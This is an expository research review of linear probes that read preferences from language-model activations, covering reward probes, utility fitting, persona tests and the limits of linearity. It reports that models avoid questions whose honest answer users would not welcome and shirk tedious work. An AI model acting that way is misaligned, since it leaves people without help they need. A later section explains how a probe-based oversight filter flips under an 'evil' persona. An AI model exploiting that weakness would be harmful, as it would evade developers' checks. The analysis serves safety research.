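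People supplied the labels for one of the four tests of Multi-Head ProbeRM, the system by Wang and colleagues that averages five probes. Professional teachers compared 1,000 pairs of responses from educational applications without knowing which model had written them. The system agreed with the teachers on 61.5% of pairs when built on Qwen3-4B and 64.4% when built on the larger Qwen3-8B. The best conventional reward model in the comparison agreed on 56.5%, and the best language model acting as a judge agreed on 60.1%.

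The judges' scores need careful interpretation because the test counts ties, refusals and unreadable verdicts as errors, and probes almost never produce any of these. Qwen3-4B scored 16.1% as a judge, far below chance, so it must have failed to give a usable verdict on many pairs.

The five probes were trained on scores from 1 to 5 that two other AI models had given each response. To check that each probe measured what its name suggested, Wang and colleagues had an AI model make 200 good responses worse in one respect at a time, with people correcting the edits. The matching probe's score always fell the most, but the size of the drop varied widely. Edits that made a response less accurate lowered the accuracy score by 0.15 points on average. Edits that made it less clear lowered the clarity score by 0.93 and the compliance score by 0.86.

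The final score is the average of the five, so it fell by at most 0.15 when an answer lost accuracy, while those two probes alone lowered it by 0.36 when an answer lost clarity. The edits to clarity may have been more severe. If not, the system would often rank a clear answer with a factual error above a correct but muddled one, much as length could make up for an error in the three-coordinate example.

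### Probes compared with asking the model

In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared probes with the same models' own judgments. They tested four model families, ranging from 0.5 to 123 billion parameters, on tasks such as judging the coherence of summaries and picking the sensible ending to a story.

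Their method starts with a prompt that contains both texts and asks which is better in some respect. The researchers complete it once with "Choice 1" and once with "Choice 2", and record the last layer's activations at the final token each time. Because the two versions differ only in the answer, subtracting one activation vector from the other removes most of what they share. The researchers train a supervised probe on these differences with logistic regression. They also build an unsupervised probe from the direction along which the differences vary most, which they find without labels.

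For every model except the smallest, the unsupervised probes agreed with human labels more often than the model's own verdicts did, even when those verdicts were averaged over both orders of the texts. Supervised probes trained on 5,000 examples did better still, and also beat Gemma 2 models fine-tuned on the same number of examples.

This adds to the evidence that a judge's activations can contain information missing from its verdict. But as in Mukherjee and Sitaram's experiment, the prompt contains both texts, so the probe can't score one text alone. Comparing every pair among ten outputs would take 45 comparisons and 90 runs of the model, whereas giving each output its own preference score would take ten runs.

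Maiya and colleagues also removed the probe's direction from the activations at every layer while the models judged pairs from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations. The models' F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and reflect both false positives and false negatives, changed by at most 0.03. The models evidently did not need that direction to judge the pairs, although it predicted human choices well.

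Training with labels improved probes on the task the labels came from, but not always on other tasks. With Llama 3.1 70B, supervised probes each trained on one of five other datasets had F1 scores between 0.58 and 0.77 on a set of news summaries. Unsupervised probes trained on the same five datasets all scored 0.76.

### What preference training adds

Maiya and colleagues used only models that had already gone through some form of preference learning, so their results can't separate what a model learns by predicting text from what it learns from preferences.

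In an earlier analysis of Ouro under the second version's protocol, a linear probe had 55.5% accuracy on the base model, 56.5% on Ouro-Thinking, and 57.0% on Ouro-RLTT, which was tuned with reinforcement learning. The truncation error lowered all three figures, by about four points if ties get half credit. Only the 1.5-point gap between the base model and Ouro-RLTT was larger than chance would readily explain. Most of the signal the probe could read was therefore present before the later tuning. That tuning was meant to improve reasoning, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of training on human preferences.

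Wang and colleagues tested the effect of preference training more directly by fitting their probes to Qwen3 with and without it. Skipping it lowered the average over four benchmarks from 66.0 to 64.7% for the smaller model and from 68.1 to 66.0% for the larger. The conventional reward models from the same preference training averaged 61.3% and 62.5%, more than three points below the probes on the untuned models. The detailed scores from the AI teachers therefore seem to have mattered more than tuning the representation. The untuned models were not purely pretrained, however, because Qwen3 had already been trained as an assistant. The averages are also not pairwise accuracies, since one benchmark mostly involves picking the best of four responses.

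The effect of preference training also depends on which quality the probe predicts. Huo and colleagues froze a range of reward models and fitted linear classifiers to labels for six qualities of single responses. The classifiers averaged 75.2% on LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general assistant, and 79.6% on GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, a reward model of the same family and size. The score for harmlessness rose from 80.4% to 90.9%, and scores for the other five qualities rose by two to five points each.

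Some reward models did worse on harmlessness than general assistant models of similar size. UltraRM-13B and RM-Gemma-2B both scored exactly 54.5%, compared with 78.1% and 68.7% for their general counterparts. Identical scores from such different models suggest that both classifiers gave every response the more common label. Preference training may have made harmlessness harder to read from the representations, or the classifiers may have learned too little from their single pass over the training data.

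*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) applies linear probes to every layer of three small models before and after six kinds of preference training. The table gives the accuracy at the best layer for four of these training methods. PPO and GRPO are forms of reinforcement learning, DPO trains directly on preference pairs, and KTO trains on single outputs labelled good or bad.

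| Model | Before | PPO | DPO | GRPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 76.6% | 76.6% | 76.7% | 81.8% | 92.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84.4% | 84.7% | 80.3% | 94.6% | 95.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 89.0% | 89.0% | 84.7% | 94.8% | 97.0% |

The figures suggest that preference training can make preferences much easier to read, leave them as they were, or make them harder to read, though the figures may be inflated. The probes were evaluated by five-fold cross-validation on two rows per pair, a difference and its mirror image, and the paper does not mention keeping both rows in the same fold. If they were separated, the results have the same leak that produced Kirin's 84.5%. The inflation would be smaller here because there were 10,000 pairs, but it may differ between training methods. Each method's pairs also seem to come from its own version of the data, so the columns may not be fully comparable.

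The Qwen3-4B result also used different labels, from UltraFeedback, a dataset that an AI model annotated. One AI model's choices are likely to be more consistent than those of many people, which could explain part of the gap between 61.5% for Ouro and 89.0% for Qwen3-4B.

A model can represent the difference between good and bad outputs without being able to produce good ones. After SmolLM3 was trained with KTO, the probe's accuracy was 16 points higher, but the model's score on a conversation benchmark fell from 4.84 to 4.70 out of 10. After training with another method, ORPO, Llama's score on the benchmark fell from 6.33 to 2.12, yet a probe still predicted the labels with 78.6% accuracy.

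The studies agree more on which layers work best. Sinha and colleagues found the best layers of the original models between about 40 and 70% of the way through the network. Maiya and colleagues' supervised probes improved steadily over the early layers and levelled off 40 to 50% of the way through. Beyond that point, the choice of layer matters little. Wang and colleagues lost only 0.8 points with the smaller model and 0.2 with the larger by using the last layer alone instead of six layers together.

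### The ceiling set by disagreement

When people disagree about which output is better, no scorer can match every label. Maiya and colleagues report that human judges agreed 80% of the time on MT-Bench. The highest possible accuracy depends on how the disagreement is spread across pairs, so it need not be 80%.

Suppose that for a given pair a share q of people prefers the more popular output. A perfect scorer always picks that output and matches a randomly chosen person with probability q. Two randomly chosen people agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². If q is the same for every pair, and a is the overall rate of agreement, the ceiling is

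(1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

For a = 0.8, this ceiling is 89%. If people are instead unanimous about 60% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, they still agree 80% of the time (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8), but a perfect scorer is also right only 80% of the time. Every other pattern of disagreement with 80% agreement gives a ceiling between these two values.

These limits apply when each test label records one person's choice. Maiya and colleagues used the majority vote of several judges, which is more stable than a single judge's choice, so higher accuracy is possible. Their probes had F1 scores of about 0.8 on MT-Bench, which probably left room for improvement.

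HH-RLHF has only one choice per pair, so we can't use it to measure how often people would agree. If they agreed 65% of the time, the highest achievable accuracy would lie between 65 and 77%, and the nonlinear network's 64.9% could be close to that ceiling or well below it. Results from other methods narrow the range somewhat, since the ceiling can't be lower than the accuracy of any properly tested scorer. The first version of Kirin's paper cited trained reward models with 72 to 75% accuracy, in a comparison that later versions withdrew. If those models were tested on comparable pairs, the linear probe on Ouro is at least ten percentage points below the ceiling.

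Mistaken labels affect training and testing differently. In training, random mistakes partly cancel out as the number of pairs grows. In testing they lower the measured accuracy however many pairs there are. If a share e of the test labels is wrong at random, and a scorer agrees with the correct labels with probability p, its measured accuracy is

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

With e = 20%, a measured 61.5% corresponds to p = 69%. This correction assumes that mistakes are equally common on easy and hard pairs. People probably make more mistakes when two outputs are close in quality, which is also when a probe is most likely to fail.

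Collecting several labels for each of a few thousand of the pairs would show how much of the error comes from the probe. If the probe were much more accurate on pairs where people are unanimous, disagreement would explain much of the low average. If its accuracy stayed near 61% even on those pairs, the representation or the linear readout would be the cause.

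## The model's own preferences and those of its judges

Researchers trained most of the probes described so far on choices made by people, or by AI models standing in for people. They can also fit a probe to the choices of the model whose activations it reads. The arithmetic is the same, but the score then predicts what the model tends to choose, which may differ from what people prefer.

Either kind of probe may track a descriptive property that correlates with the choices, such as topic, rather than preference. For example, Gemma-3-27B strongly favours mathematics problems, so a direction that only separated mathematics from everything else would predict many of its choices. Peiris (2026) makes the same point about emotion directions in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, arguing that fitting to labels recovers whatever part of the representation correlates with them.

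Human preference, model choice and description usually agree, so comparisons often can't separate them, just as they couldn't separate quality from length in the earlier example. Suppose one coordinate represents how inclined the model is to produce an output, and another how harmless the output is. For a well-behaved assistant, a harmless output is (1, 1) and a harmful one is (−1, −1). The weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all give the harmless output a score four points higher.

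If the model takes on a persona that wants to do harm, the harmless output becomes (−1, 1) and the harmful one (1, −1). With weights (2, 0), the harmful output leads by four points. With (1, 1) the two tie, and with (0, 2) the harmless output still leads by four.

### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) developed a procedure for measuring a model's preferences that several later studies have adopted. They wrote 500 short descriptions of states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 language models which of two they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always answers "A" is scored as indifferent.

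They then fitted a utility to each option. In their version of the Thurstone model, the utility of option x varies from one choice to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ_x and variance σ_x². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the model should choose x 76% of the time. If both standard deviations are 0.3, it should do so 99% of the time. The variances thus allow for options about which the model is inconsistent.

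Five hundred options form 124,750 pairs, so an algorithm picks the comparisons likely to be most informative. The fitted utilities are useful only if they predict the choices well, which they couldn't do if the model often chose A over B, B over C, and C over A. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed such a cycle, and the fit improved with scale. Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the utilities from the activations for a single option. In larger models, these probes were nearly as accurate as the utilities themselves.

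They warn against confusing such utilities with the output of a reward model trained on human feedback. The utilities also depend on the setting. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models make the same choices with no writing task and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of 50 outcomes stayed the same, but the rates at which the models traded one outcome for another, such as lives in one region for lives in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47.

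### Predicting which tasks a model will choose

Mazeika and colleagues relied on stated preferences, and the models never received the outcomes they chose. In the study by Gilg and colleagues, the model had to carry out the task it chose. The 6,000 tasks came from real conversations with chatbots, general instructions, competition mathematics, harmful requests and prompts that set values against each other.

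The ridge probe predicts the resulting utilities from the activations for a single task, with no rival task in the prompt. The researchers tested it against utilities from a separate round of choices on new tasks. For a harder test, they sorted the tasks into 14 topics, trained the probe on 13 and predicted the utilities in the remaining one, repeating this for every topic. The table gives the correlations between predicted and fitted utilities.

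| Model | New tasks | Topics left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.867 | 0.834 |
| Qwen-3.5-122B | 0.943 | 0.872 |

These results look much better than the 61% pairwise accuracy that a linear probe reached on human choices in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*. An earlier report of Gilg's study, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, allows a closer comparison because it gives both a correlation (0.86) and a pairwise accuracy (77%) for Gemma. But Gilg's probe has a much easier task, because it predicts a single chooser's choices between requests as different as an algebra problem and a bribery scheme, while the probe on human choices had to predict many people's verdicts on two replies to the same conversation.

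### What the text encoder rules out

A high correlation on new topics could still have a descriptive explanation, because properties such as harmfulness, difficulty and clarity of wording apply across topics. Gilg and colleagues therefore fitted a second linear probe to the same utilities, using the output of Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a text-embedding model that took no part in the choices. If this probe had predicted Gemma's utilities as well as the one fitted to Gemma's own activations did, the content of the tasks would have been enough to explain the result.

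The probes on Gemma and Qwen both did better than the encoder, especially on topics left out of training, but the size of their lead depends on which encoder is used. The earlier report used one with only 22 million parameters, which reached a correlation of 0.35 on new topics, compared with 0.82 for the Gemma probe. After a reader objected that this comparison was unfair, the author switched to Qwen3 embeddings. The new encoder closed roughly half the gap, nearly matching the 0.63 reached by a probe on the pretrained version of Gemma.

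The remaining gap has two possible explanations. Gemma's activations may contain its own valuation of the task, or training as an assistant may have taught it to form a better summary of the request at the end of the user's turn. The same reader proposed testing this by using one model's activations to predict another model's choices. If each model's activations predicted its own choices best, a better summary would not be enough to explain the gap.

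The test needs models with different preferences, which may be hard to find. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose which questions to answer. The median correlation between two models' rankings of question types was about 0.79.

### The persona test

A direct way to separate valuation from description is to keep the task fixed and change what the model favours. Gilg and colleagues did this by giving Gemma the persona of Damien Kross, who enjoys other people's suffering and finds constructive work disgusting.

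They took 500 harmful requests and had a language model rewrite each as a benign request on the same topic. They then gave Gemma a reply that fulfilled each request, instead of having Gemma write one, and measured the score at the end of the reply. The table shows the average score of the harmful version minus that of the benign version.

| Scorer | Default assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
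| Probe on Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Probe on the text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

With the default assistant, both scorers gave benign tasks higher scores than harmful ones. With the evil persona, the probe on Gemma scored harmful tasks higher, but the encoder did not. A control persona, an AI that believes it has subjective experience, reduced the difference between benign and harmful tasks without reversing it, so a persona prompt alone doesn't cause the reversal.

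The encoder's score also changed a lot, because the encoder processed the persona prompt too. A rough calculation separates the part of each score that stays fixed from the part that reverses. If the evil persona exactly reversed the model's inclinations, the fixed part would be the average of the two differences (−1.69 for Gemma and −2.12 for the encoder), and the reversing part would be half the distance between them (2.84 for Gemma and 1.11 for the encoder). On this reading, both probes mix inclination with description, as the weights (1, 1) did in the example, but in different proportions. If the reversal was only partial, the reversing parts are larger.

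The difference cleanly changed sign only on Gemma at the end of a supplied reply. At the end of the user's request on Gemma, and at both positions on Qwen, it shrank towards zero without changing sign. The encoder was not always stable either, since its scores for true and false statements swapped when the prompt ordered the model to lie.

The researchers also tested whether the probe could predict the evil persona's own choices. They measured that persona's utilities for the tasks and found a correlation of −0.146 with the assistant's. If the probe merely reproduced the assistant's utilities, with the same accuracy as before and with errors unrelated to the persona, its correlation with the persona's utilities would be about −0.13 (0.867 × −0.146). The actual correlation was +0.243. For all six personas they tested, the probe's correlation with the persona's utilities was higher than the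 correlation between the assistant's utilities and the persona's. The same pattern held for probes trained on each of the other personas.

A correlation of 0.243 is still weak, since it accounts for about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's utilities. The probes also tracked the preferences of the persona they were trained on more closely than those of the persona the model was playing. Across 30 pairings of different personas, excluding the assistant, the scores had an average correlation of 0.67 with the training persona's utilities and 0.43 with those of the persona being played.

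The result for the evil persona has also changed between versions of the study. In the earlier report, the assistant's probe scored −0.16 on this persona, but that report used a different task pool and read the activations at a different token. An earlier abstract by Gilg and colleagues called the preference representation "largely shared across personas", but the current version claims only that some preference information transfers.

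### From choices to value

Gilg and colleagues conclude that the direction is an evaluative representation, meaning one of how favourable something is to the model in its current context. The argument needs four premises:

1. The score predicts what the model chooses.
2. When the model's choices change and the task does not, the score changes with them.
3. Neither a descriptive property nor compliance with the prompt explains that change.
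4. Changing the activations along the direction changes the choices.

The correlations on new tasks and topics show that the score predicts choices. Steering, which a later section covers, changed Gemma's choices but had almost no effect on Qwen's.

There is also good evidence that the score changes when the model's choices change. Gilg and colleagues added sentences such as "you adore cheese" to the prompt and measured how much the choices and scores changed. For tasks about the subject mentioned, the change in score correlated with the change in choices at about 0.95. In a finer test, they changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography so that the character either loved or disliked some subject. The task on that subject showed the largest change in score among 50 tasks in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

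Ruling out other explanations for the change is much harder. A prompt that describes a character who adores cheese is in effect an instruction to favour cheese, and a model playing that character will choose the cheese task. The score might then measure how well a task fits the prompt.

Gilg and colleagues reply that they trained the probe on choices made without any persona prompt, so the fitting did not reward sensitivity to personas. This weakens the objection somewhat, but the training tasks included many harmful requests, which the assistant usually avoids. A feature meaning "this is a request I should carry out" would therefore have predicted the utilities well. Gilg and colleagues grant that a compliance feature could correlate with the assistant's preferences.

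They also tested prompts that gave a character conflicting preferences. If a character loves mathematics and hates cheese, the prompt doesn't determine how the character should treat a mathematics problem about cheese. The score still followed the changes in the model's choices, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.88 in two versions of the test. This rules out the possibility that the score simply detects obedience, but a score that added up how well a task fits each part of the prompt could still produce similar results.

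The most direct reply is to test models without a persona prompt. Gilg and colleagues tested versions of Llama-3.1-8B that other researchers had trained to have particular characters, such as a sarcastic or a poetic one. A probe trained on the ordinary model predicted every character's choices better than the ordinary model's utilities did, although Gilg and colleagues picked the best layer for each character separately. When they trained Qwen to be a sadist, however, the assistant's probe had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and the sadist's probe had a correlation of +0.05 with the assistant's utilities. So something other than compliance with a persona prompt probably contributes to the score, but it doesn't persist through every way of changing a model's character.

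Their other main reply is that steering can make the evil persona choose a benign task against its prompt. They say this is evidence against simple compliance, but doesn't rule out every explanation based on instructions or on how prominent a task is in the context.

Descriptive explanations are also possible. On Gemma and Qwen, the preference direction separates true statements from false ones, although the probe was trained only on choices between tasks. Gilg and colleagues present this as generalisation, but it could also mean that the direction partly tracks agreement. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) found a single axis in Qwen2.5-14B that carries both how good something is and whether a statement is correct. A high score on that axis might reflect goodness, truth or just agreement.

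A preference probe might also be measuring the model's level of engagement. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, and found that directions for pleasant emotions predicted which activities it preferred. Peiris cites a later analysis of Claude models in which emotion probe activity on preferred tasks correlated much more consistently with arousal (0.35 to 0.43) than with pleasantness (−0.14 to 0.22). A probe fitted only to choices could easily fail to separate arousal from pleasantness.

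### Do the choices reflect anything the model values?

Even a perfect measure of a model's choices may not measure what the model values. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models, and these utilities predicted 94% of new choices. They then told the models that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition. Blind judges preferred the work done for a high-utility outcome to the work done for a low-utility one 51.2% of the time (95% interval 48.7 to 53.6%).

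The models could have done better work, since a plain appeal for effort won 76.8% of its comparisons. So their choices between outcomes seem to have had little to do with what they would work for. However, *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' persistence in a task that earns a donation depends on who receives it, so the two are not completely separate.

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, tested whether a model's choices can be shifted without changing the prompt. A model described visits to two zones with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7". The researchers then had it process the same text again while they added a direction for pleasant or unpleasant feelings to its activations, but only in the passages about one of the zones. They switched the intervention off before asking the model to choose a zone. In five of seven models, the choice shifted towards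 the zone with the more pleasant activations. Gemma-3-27B, the model on which Gilg and colleagues have their strongest results, did not show the effect clearly.

Something like value can therefore influence choice without an instruction, but it is unclear whose value it is. In the three models tested for this, the effect was about as large when the passages described visits by a person called Maya. When the models were asked what a third person who had never been to either zone would choose, their predictions shifted at least as much as their own choices did. The activations seem to have represented the zone as good for anyone.

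### A score that follows the model

The direction's readings change with the model's inclinations, which matters more for oversight than whether the direction represents value. Suppose a developer blocks outputs with low scores on Gilg's probe. Under the default assistant, this works on average, because harmful replies score 4.52 points below benign ones. The developer most needs the filter when a user gives the model the evil persona, but harmful replies then score higher than benign ones, so the filter tends to block the benign ones.

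The text encoder would have been the safer choice in this case because it ranked harmful replies below benign ones under both personas. It did not follow the persona, which makes it a worse measure of the model's preferences but a better overseer. It is not a general solution, though, because its ranking of true and false statements reversed when the prompt ordered the model to lie.

The model's preferences can be a poor standard even without an unusual persona. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, all 20 models avoided questions whose honest answer the user would not welcome. The effect was −310 Elo points, which means that, other things being equal, a model would pick such a question over one without that drawback about 14% of the time. The models also chose the shorter version of a task more often when the work was tedious. A score fitted to these choices would be low for tedious work and for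 questions that call for unwelcome honesty, though people may badly need an assistant's help with both.

Fitting the probe to human choices may not change its direction enough. If people approved of nearly everything the assistant was inclined to write in the training data, the fit could still put much of its weight on inclination, as the weights (1, 1) did. Developers can check this with outputs where approval and inclination differ, such as harmful replies under a persona that favours them, or honest replies that the model tends to avoid. Such pairs belong in the training data as well as the test, since the regression can't separate approval from inclination without them.

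## What the linearity assumption requires

Better training pairs can stop a probe from confusing approval with inclination, but the score remains a weighted sum. That form suits people's preferences only if three claims hold:

1. The model encodes the concepts people care about as directions.
2. People's preferences amount to a weighted sum of those concepts.
3. Each output has one value, whatever the alternative.

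*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) documents that many papers cite the hypothesis to justify linear methods in general, but the hypothesis covers only the claim that models represent concepts as directions. A model could encode harmfulness and compliance perfectly as directions even though people combine the two in a way that no weighted sum matches. And if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no score can reproduce their preferences, however well the model represents the outputs.

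### Concepts as directions

The hypothesis grew out of work on word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "queen" from the vector for "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", which suggests that one direction stands for gender. How well this arithmetic works depends on the test. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one collection and fewer than 30% in a larger one.

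Researchers have since found approximate directions in language models for truthfulness, refusal, political leaning, the sentiment of film reviews, and the latitude and longitude of places. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives two reasons to expect such directions. Networks apply many linear maps, which can manipulate information with little distortion if it is stored in directions. Networks also repeatedly rescale their activation vectors, which favours storing information in a vector's direction rather than its length.

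Models don't represent every concept along a straight line. GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle. A weighted sum can still pick out the weekend, because Saturday and Sunday are neighbours and a straight line can separate them from the other days. But if someone prefers meetings on Monday, Wednesday and Friday to meetings on Tuesday and Thursday, the preferred and rejected days alternate around the circle. No straight line separates them, so a linear probe would need some other coordinate that distinguishes the two groups. Other models place numbers along a spiral. Some recurrent networks, an older design, arrange tokens in concentric layers and encode a token's position as its distance from the centre. A weighted sum can't recover that distance, because the sum rises towards one side of the layers and falls towards the other, while the distance rises towards both.

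These cases refute the strong version of the hypothesis, that models encode all features as directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* calls a version of this claim "almost certainly false". The weak version, that models encode some features this way, is hard to refute because a defender can always reply that a counterexample isn't one of those features. Lee and colleagues therefore propose stating the hypothesis for one feature, at one place in one model, on one distribution of texts, with a limit on the error. Held-out pairwise accuracy tests a hypothesis of this narrow kind, so a good result for helpfulness in one model doesn't establish anything about honesty in another.

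It is only partly clear which concepts models represent as directions. One study in the survey found linear relations between subjects and objects that often occur together in the training data, such as countries and their capitals, but not between rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives. If the same holds for qualities of outputs, probes should do better on qualities that people write about often than on obscure technical ones. The mathematical arguments for linear structure apply to the final layer, so they don't explain why most experiments find the clearest directions in the middle layers, where several of the preference probes described earlier also worked best.

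Even a feature with its own direction can be hard to read. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes representing features linearly, which means that the activations are a sum of feature directions, from recovering each feature with a weighted sum of the activations. A model can meet both conditions and still store exponentially more features than it has neurons, but only if the feature directions overlap. If two unit-length directions have a cosine of 0.1, projecting onto one also picks up a tenth of the other feature.

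### When the value of compliance depends on the request

Even if the model encodes every relevant concept as a clean direction, preferences may not be a weighted sum of those concepts. People generally want an assistant to comply with benign requests and refuse harmful ones. Let one coordinate be 1 if the request is harmful and another be 1 if the output complies, with weights a and b. For a benign request, compliance scores b and refusal scores 0. For a harmful request, compliance scores a + b and refusal scores a. The difference is b in both cases, so no choice of weights can favor compliance with benign requests and refusal of harmful ones.

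When the probe compares two outputs, the weight on harmfulness cancels because both respond to the same request. The comparison then depends only on b, the weight on compliance, so the probe always favours compliance if b is positive and always favours refusal if b is negative. If half the training pairs involve harmful requests, and people prefer refusal on those as consistently as they prefer compliance on the rest, the best fit is b = 0 and the probe does no better than chance.

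A third coordinate, the product of the other two, repairs this. It is 1 only when an output complies with a harmful request. The weights (0, 1, −2) then give the right order in both cases:

| Request | Output | Harmful | Complies | Product | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Complies | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Benign | Refuses | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Complies | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Harmful | Refuses | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

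The score is still linear, but it now depends on a coordinate that already combines the request with the response. A linear score can account for context only if the representation contains such combinations.

Deep networks often do compute interactions between features. The best-known example is a small model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes on its fourth of seven layers distinguished the current player's discs from the opponent's with 99% accuracy. Earlier probes for black versus white discs had reached only 62 to 75%, which looked like evidence against linear encoding. If black is +1 and white is −1, multiplying a disc's colour by the current player's colour gives +1 when the disc belongs to that player. The network had computed this interaction and stored the result as a direction, because ownership matters more than colour for choosing a legal move.

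A network can compute the product in the table exactly with a single unit, max(0, harmful + complies − 1). Computing it would also help a language model predict text, since the text that follows a dangerous set of instructions differs from the text that follows a recipe or a refusal. An assistant that has learned to refuse must recognise harmful requests before it answers. If the combination is missing, training a full reward model can create it, but fitting a probe can't.

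The model may not compute the combination a linear probe needs. For example, it may combine harm and compliance for requests about weapons but not for unusual financial fraud, and the probe would then favour compliance with the fraud. Adding every product and square to the probe's inputs would take a lot of computation, since 2,048 coordinates have about 2.1 million of them. A small nonlinear network can learn the useful ones instead. On Ouro, such a network does modestly better than the linear probe, which suggests that missing combinations reduce the linear probe's performance there, but not by much on average.

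### Thresholds, diminishing returns and absolute priorities

Suppose a user asks for at most 100 words. Readers may not care whether an answer has 60 or 90 words, but they object to 120. A score linear in length has to give the same difference between 60 and 90 words as between 90 and 120. A coordinate that is 1 for answers over the limit and 0 otherwise lets a linear score penalize only those answers. If its weight is −3 and everything else is equal, readers should prefer the 90-word answer to the 120-word one 95% of the time. Since the limit comes from the prompt, this coordinate must combine information from the prompt and the output.

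Sometimes more of a quality helps at first and then hurts. For example, the value of an explanation with t worked examples might be 4t − t², which is 0, 3, 4, 3 and 0 for zero to four examples. No weight on t alone can put the peak at two. If the representation contained both t and t², the weights 4 and −1 would reproduce the values exactly.

Diminishing returns without a peak are less of a problem when only one quality varies. If the value is the square root of t, a score of t still ranks every output correctly. Sun and colleagues point out more generally that selecting the best output requires only the right order, so any increasing transformation of the true reward works.

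A linear score can misrank answers when people trade one quality against another. Suppose the value of an answer is the square root of its clarity plus the square root of its accuracy. An answer that scores 4 on both is worth 4, while an answer that scores 9 on one and 0 on the other is worth 3. A weighted sum with weights a for clarity and b for accuracy gives the balanced answer 4a + 4b and the two lopsided answers 9a and 9b. To rank the balanced answer first, the weights must satisfy 4b > 5a and 4a > 5b. Adding these gives 4(a + b) > 5(a + b), which is impossible when both weights are positive. Any linear score with positive weights on clarity and accuracy therefore ranks one of the lopsided answers at least as high as the balanced one.

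Absolute priorities, such as "never accept an error for the sake of style", look even less linear, but a large weight can have the same effect. In the example with usefulness, error and length, the weights were (2, −1, 0.5). If usefulness varies by at most 5 units and length by at most 10, together they can change the score by at most 15 points. With a weight of −16 on error, one error therefore outweighs any difference in usefulness and length.

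A large weight also multiplies inaccuracies in the model's representation of error. If that representation is off by 0.2, the score moves by 3.2 points, more than a unit of usefulness. Among outputs with no errors, this noise could decide the ranking. A strict priority works best when the model represents the decisive quality almost perfectly. Developers who need a strict priority may do better to check for that quality separately.

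Choices alone often don't reveal whether someone has an absolute priority. *Measurements of Rationality* used pairs of options with scores on three attributes, such as 90:20:40 and 70:30:60, to distinguish people who decide by one attribute from people who add up the scores. Someone who looks only at the first attribute picks the first option, while someone who weighs all three equally picks the second, which totals 160 against 150. But someone who adds up the scores also picks the first option if they give the first attribute more than 1.5 times the weight of each of the others. Only pairs with a small difference on the important attribute and large differences on the rest can distinguish a strict priority from a heavy weight.

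### Preferences that run in a circle

Extra coordinates can repair every case so far, because each output still had a definite value. Cycles are different. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the scores would have to satisfy

s(A) > s(B) > s(C) > s(A)

so s(A) would have to exceed itself. The argument doesn't depend on how the model computes s, so no neural network that gives each output one number can represent the cycle.

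Suppose each preference in the cycle has a probability of 70%. Each then has log-odds of about 0.85, and the three add up to about 2.54. Under the Bradley-Terry model, log-odds are differences between scores, so they must add up to zero around any cycle. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best fit gives all three outputs the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Any strict ranking matches at most two of the three preferences.

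A preference table can also be partly cyclic. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, split such tables into a linear part, which comes from giving each item a single score, and a cyclic part. Suppose A, B and C have scores of 1, 0 and −1, so the linear part favours A over C by 2. A cyclic part of 0.5 in favour of C reduces this to 1.5. The ranking stays the same, but Bradley-Terry no longer fits exactly. A cyclic part of 3 makes C preferred to A, which creates a cycle.

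Ordinary preference data can't show how common cycles are, because each output usually appears in only one pair. Studies that test all three pairs in a triple suggest that individuals produce few cycles. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* describes violations of transitivity as relatively scarce. In *Ordering motivation and Likert scale ratings*, 8% of 2,223 triples of people's motives were inconsistent. The same participants were inconsistent about age, height and weight 2.6% of the time. Those quantities have a true order, so roughly a third of the 8% may be ordinary mistakes.

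AI judges vary more in how often their preferences form cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which studies long answers to questions, found cycles in 4.7% of triples judged by GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5, compared with the 25% that coin flips would produce. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang et al.) found fewer cycles in more capable models when they chose between Quora questions (a correlation of −0.67 across 20 models). Part of this trend came from weaker models that favoured options in a certain position.

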